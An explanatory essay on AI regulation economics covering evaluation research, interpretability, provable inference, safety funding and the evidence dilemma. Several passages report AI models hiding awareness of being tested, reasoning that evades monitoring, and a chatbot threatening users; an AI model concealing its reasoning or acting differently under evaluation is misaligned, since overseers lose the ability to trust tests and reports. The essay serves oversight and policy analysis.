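### Why evaluation science belongs to both budgets

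Evaluation science is research into how to test models, monitor them and check developers' claims about them. In the model, it might produce a test that catches 90% of risky developers and wrongly flags only 5% of safe ones. Even if the safeguard still cost 30, the targeted rule would then gain 0.6 per developer instead of losing 0.8, so better measurement alone would make regulation worthwhile.

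Evaluation science counts as research because other people can copy a good method without paying for it. It also provides the measurements that regulation relies on, much as chemistry provides the carbon content of coal for a carbon tax. A government that divides its money into "research" and "regulation" could easily leave evaluation science out of both.

Some of the current work is in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to understand models' mechanisms completely. In December 2026 the team prioritized work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and tracing why a model misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier.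 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, calls it a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly.

Anthropic made this change partly because reading a model's answers and written reasoning, the usual way to monitor it, may be getting less reliable. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. In the invented example, if the test's catch rate fell from 80% to 50%, the targeted rule's gain with a safeguard costing 10 would fall from 4 to 2.2. Some evaluation research is therefore necessary just to keep regulators as well informed as they are now.

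A method that Anthropic published in May 2026 shows how the same work can serve both safety research and regulation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe another copy's internal state in words. A third copy had to reconstruct that state from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have contained much of the original information. When the researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model's internal state represented the situation as a test, but its output didn't mention this.

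An official would want to know that about any model whose test results she relied on. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey says such tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained versions for popular open models, so rivals and public evaluators can build on the work for free. But the method requires access to a model's internal activity, which the developer of a closed model can withhold. Outsiders therefore need the developer's permission or legal authority to use the method on closed models, which are the ones that matter most.

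### Proving which model answered

Other researchers are working on verification, which would let a regulator check a developer's claim without trusting the developer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model produced a particular answer. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, and each answer comes with a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. The proof reveals nothing about the weights.

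FlashProve would help with a problem like Volkswagen's, where cars behaved differently in tests than on the road. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that outside evaluators could use it to confirm that they are testing the model a company actually serves to customers. Regulators could check that a company's chips were running approved models.

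On a large open model from Meta, producing a proof with FlashProve took 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model normally. Checking the proof took about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens (the word fragments that models process) a second, while the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

A regulator may not need proof of every answer, which would still be far too expensive. If it demanded proofs for one answer in a thousand, chosen at random afterwards, the developer's computing costs would rise by about 7% to 9.5%. For one in ten thousand, the increase would be below 1%. Because the developer couldn't know in advance which answers the regulator would pick, it would have to keep enough records to prove any of them later.

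A proof of this kind shows which model gave an answer, but not whether that model is safe. It also can't reveal a model that the company runs on chips the regulator doesn't know about. FlashProve would make an existing rule cheaper to enforce, but officials would still need the tests to decide which models to approve.

Developers are also proposing what regulators should measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic published its own figures as a first snapshot. The proposal is useful because outsiders could hardly have designed such measures without knowing how the company works, but it also lets a regulated company influence which numbers its regulator looks at.

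Anthropic has its own reasons to pay for much of this work, so a government grant might replace money the company would have spent anyway. Public money probably does more for methods that developers have little interest in, such as tests that work without the developer's help or ways to detect that a developer has coached its model. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Governments would do well to fund research into those limits, because a company selling a monitored model has little reason to publicize where the monitoring fails.

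### How much goes to research and how much to governance

There doesn't seem to be a reliable current figure for how spending is divided between technical safety research and governance. The most recent split comes from a database of grants in *A genealogy of AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About $40 million | Estimated spending on AI safety by donors in the effective altruism movement |
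| 2023 | $24.6 million on technical safety, $18.4 million on governance | Grants that the LessWrong database could itemise |
| 2025 | About $550 million | Eleven funders' AI safety grants, with no split |
| 2026 | About $1.8 billion expected | The same eleven funders, with no split |

The 2019 estimate comes from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The last two totals are sums of figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which says that many of its numbers are best guesses and that it counts some money twice. One funder, Coefficient Giving, accounts for nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total. The rows cover different things, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the growth since 2023 is probably real and large.

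In 2023 governance received about 43% of the money in the two categories. Applying that share to 2026 would be a mistake. The database's largest category is "field-building", with $326 million of roughly $764 million in itemised grants up to mid-2026. It includes training programmes, fellowships and large government programmes such as the taskforce that became Britain's AI Security Institute. That body does evaluation research and advises regulators, but it is listed under field-building rather than research or governance.

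The database lists only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, although researchers publish a great deal on it. This is probably because companies pay for much of the work themselves, and grant databases don't include company salaries or computing power. Developers may well spend more on safety research than all donors combined, but outsiders can't calculate the total. A government that wanted to correct the balance between research and regulation would first have to ask developers what they already spend.

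Public evaluators' budgets are easier to find, but they don't separate spending on developing new tests from spending on running existing ones.

### The evidence dilemma

A government also has to decide what to do first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the choice between acting too early and too late an "evidence dilemma". According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, the dilemma arises because AI advances quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly.

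The dilemma is worse for risks that may come from future capabilities. According to the report, researchers still rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory to study these risks, while the evidence is now robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Even collecting the existing evidence takes too long. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to publish an update to the report's first edition before the next one was due.

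The model can show when waiting makes sense. Suppose the harm from a risky developer is 60 a year, the safeguard costs 10 a year, and the test will be ready in a year. A blanket rule gains 2 per developer each year, compared with 7.2 for a targeted rule.

| Policy | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the test | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Blanket rule now, targeted rule later | 2 | 7.2 | 9.2 |
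| Blanket rule that nobody can change | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Acting at once is best if the government can revise the rule when the evidence arrives. If it can't, waiting is better, because an early rule would block a much better one. The choice between acting and waiting therefore depends partly on how easily a legislature can revise its rules. A rule that expires after two years unless the legislature renews it would make acting early less risky. But if the harm were back at 40, the blanket rule would lose 2 in the first year, and waiting would be right even for a government that could revise the rule later.

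### Buying the information first

Some rules mainly produce evidence, so a government can adopt them before it knows how dangerous AI is. Ziosi and her co-authors defend California's law as a way to inform later policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the general case by separating substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation.

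They argue that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner. They list fifteen process rules, including registering models, documenting computing power, protecting whistleblowers, and letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers. In February 2025, Britain, Canada and the United States had each fully adopted only one of the fifteen, a government AI institute. The EU had adopted nine. American states have since added several, such as incident reporting.

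The case for collecting information first is strongest for measures like registration. If the threshold is badly set and covers the wrong company, that company fills in some forms, and Casper and colleagues reasonably call the cost negligible. Other measures on the list could cause bigger problems than paperwork. A duty to publish test results can discourage testing, and too many reports can make the important ones hard to find. A government can still collect information first, but it has to design these duties as carefully as any other rule.

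Companies may also object that evidence will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of collecting it. This reply addresses the public's interest, but it is unlikely to reassure a developer that expects the evidence to be unfavorable.

### When gathering evidence becomes a reason to wait

Casper and colleagues spend most of their paper warning about the opposite mistake. Industries have often called for more research to put off regulation. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence, and a 1990 paper that called the science of climate change too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run the company's campaign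 of delay and later regretted it. He wrote that a "demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

The evidence that does reach governments can also be unrepresentative. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened its users, and according to Casper and colleagues the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings. Formal consultations have a similar weakness. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which examines the evidence in public comments on American AI policy, describes the danger of "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of their submissions.

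History supports the warning, but it doesn't show that everyone who asks for evidence about AI is stalling. Casper and colleagues point out that a 2024 article advocating evidence-based AI policy didn't list the company affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. That is a good reason to read the article sceptically, but it called for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies, which is close to what Casper and colleagues say about substantive rules.

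California is a mildly encouraging case because the demand for evidence delayed regulation there but also led to a law that could supply it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. The following year the state passed SB 53, under which it now collects some of that evidence.

Whether developers want the evidence depends on which rule applies until it arrives. In the example with a harm of 60, suppose no rule applies until the test is ready. Once it is ready, the test will cost the average developer 2.4 a year, because 24% of developers will have to pay 10 for the safeguard. Each year of delay saves developers money on average, so they have a reason to keep asking for further study.

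Now suppose the blanket rule applies until the test is ready. Every developer pays 10 a year, and the test will save the average developer 7.6 of that. Even a developer that knows it is risky can expect to save 2, since the test misses one risky developer in five. All developers therefore have a reason to help finish the test quickly. They would also like it to be lenient, so someone other than the developers should write it.
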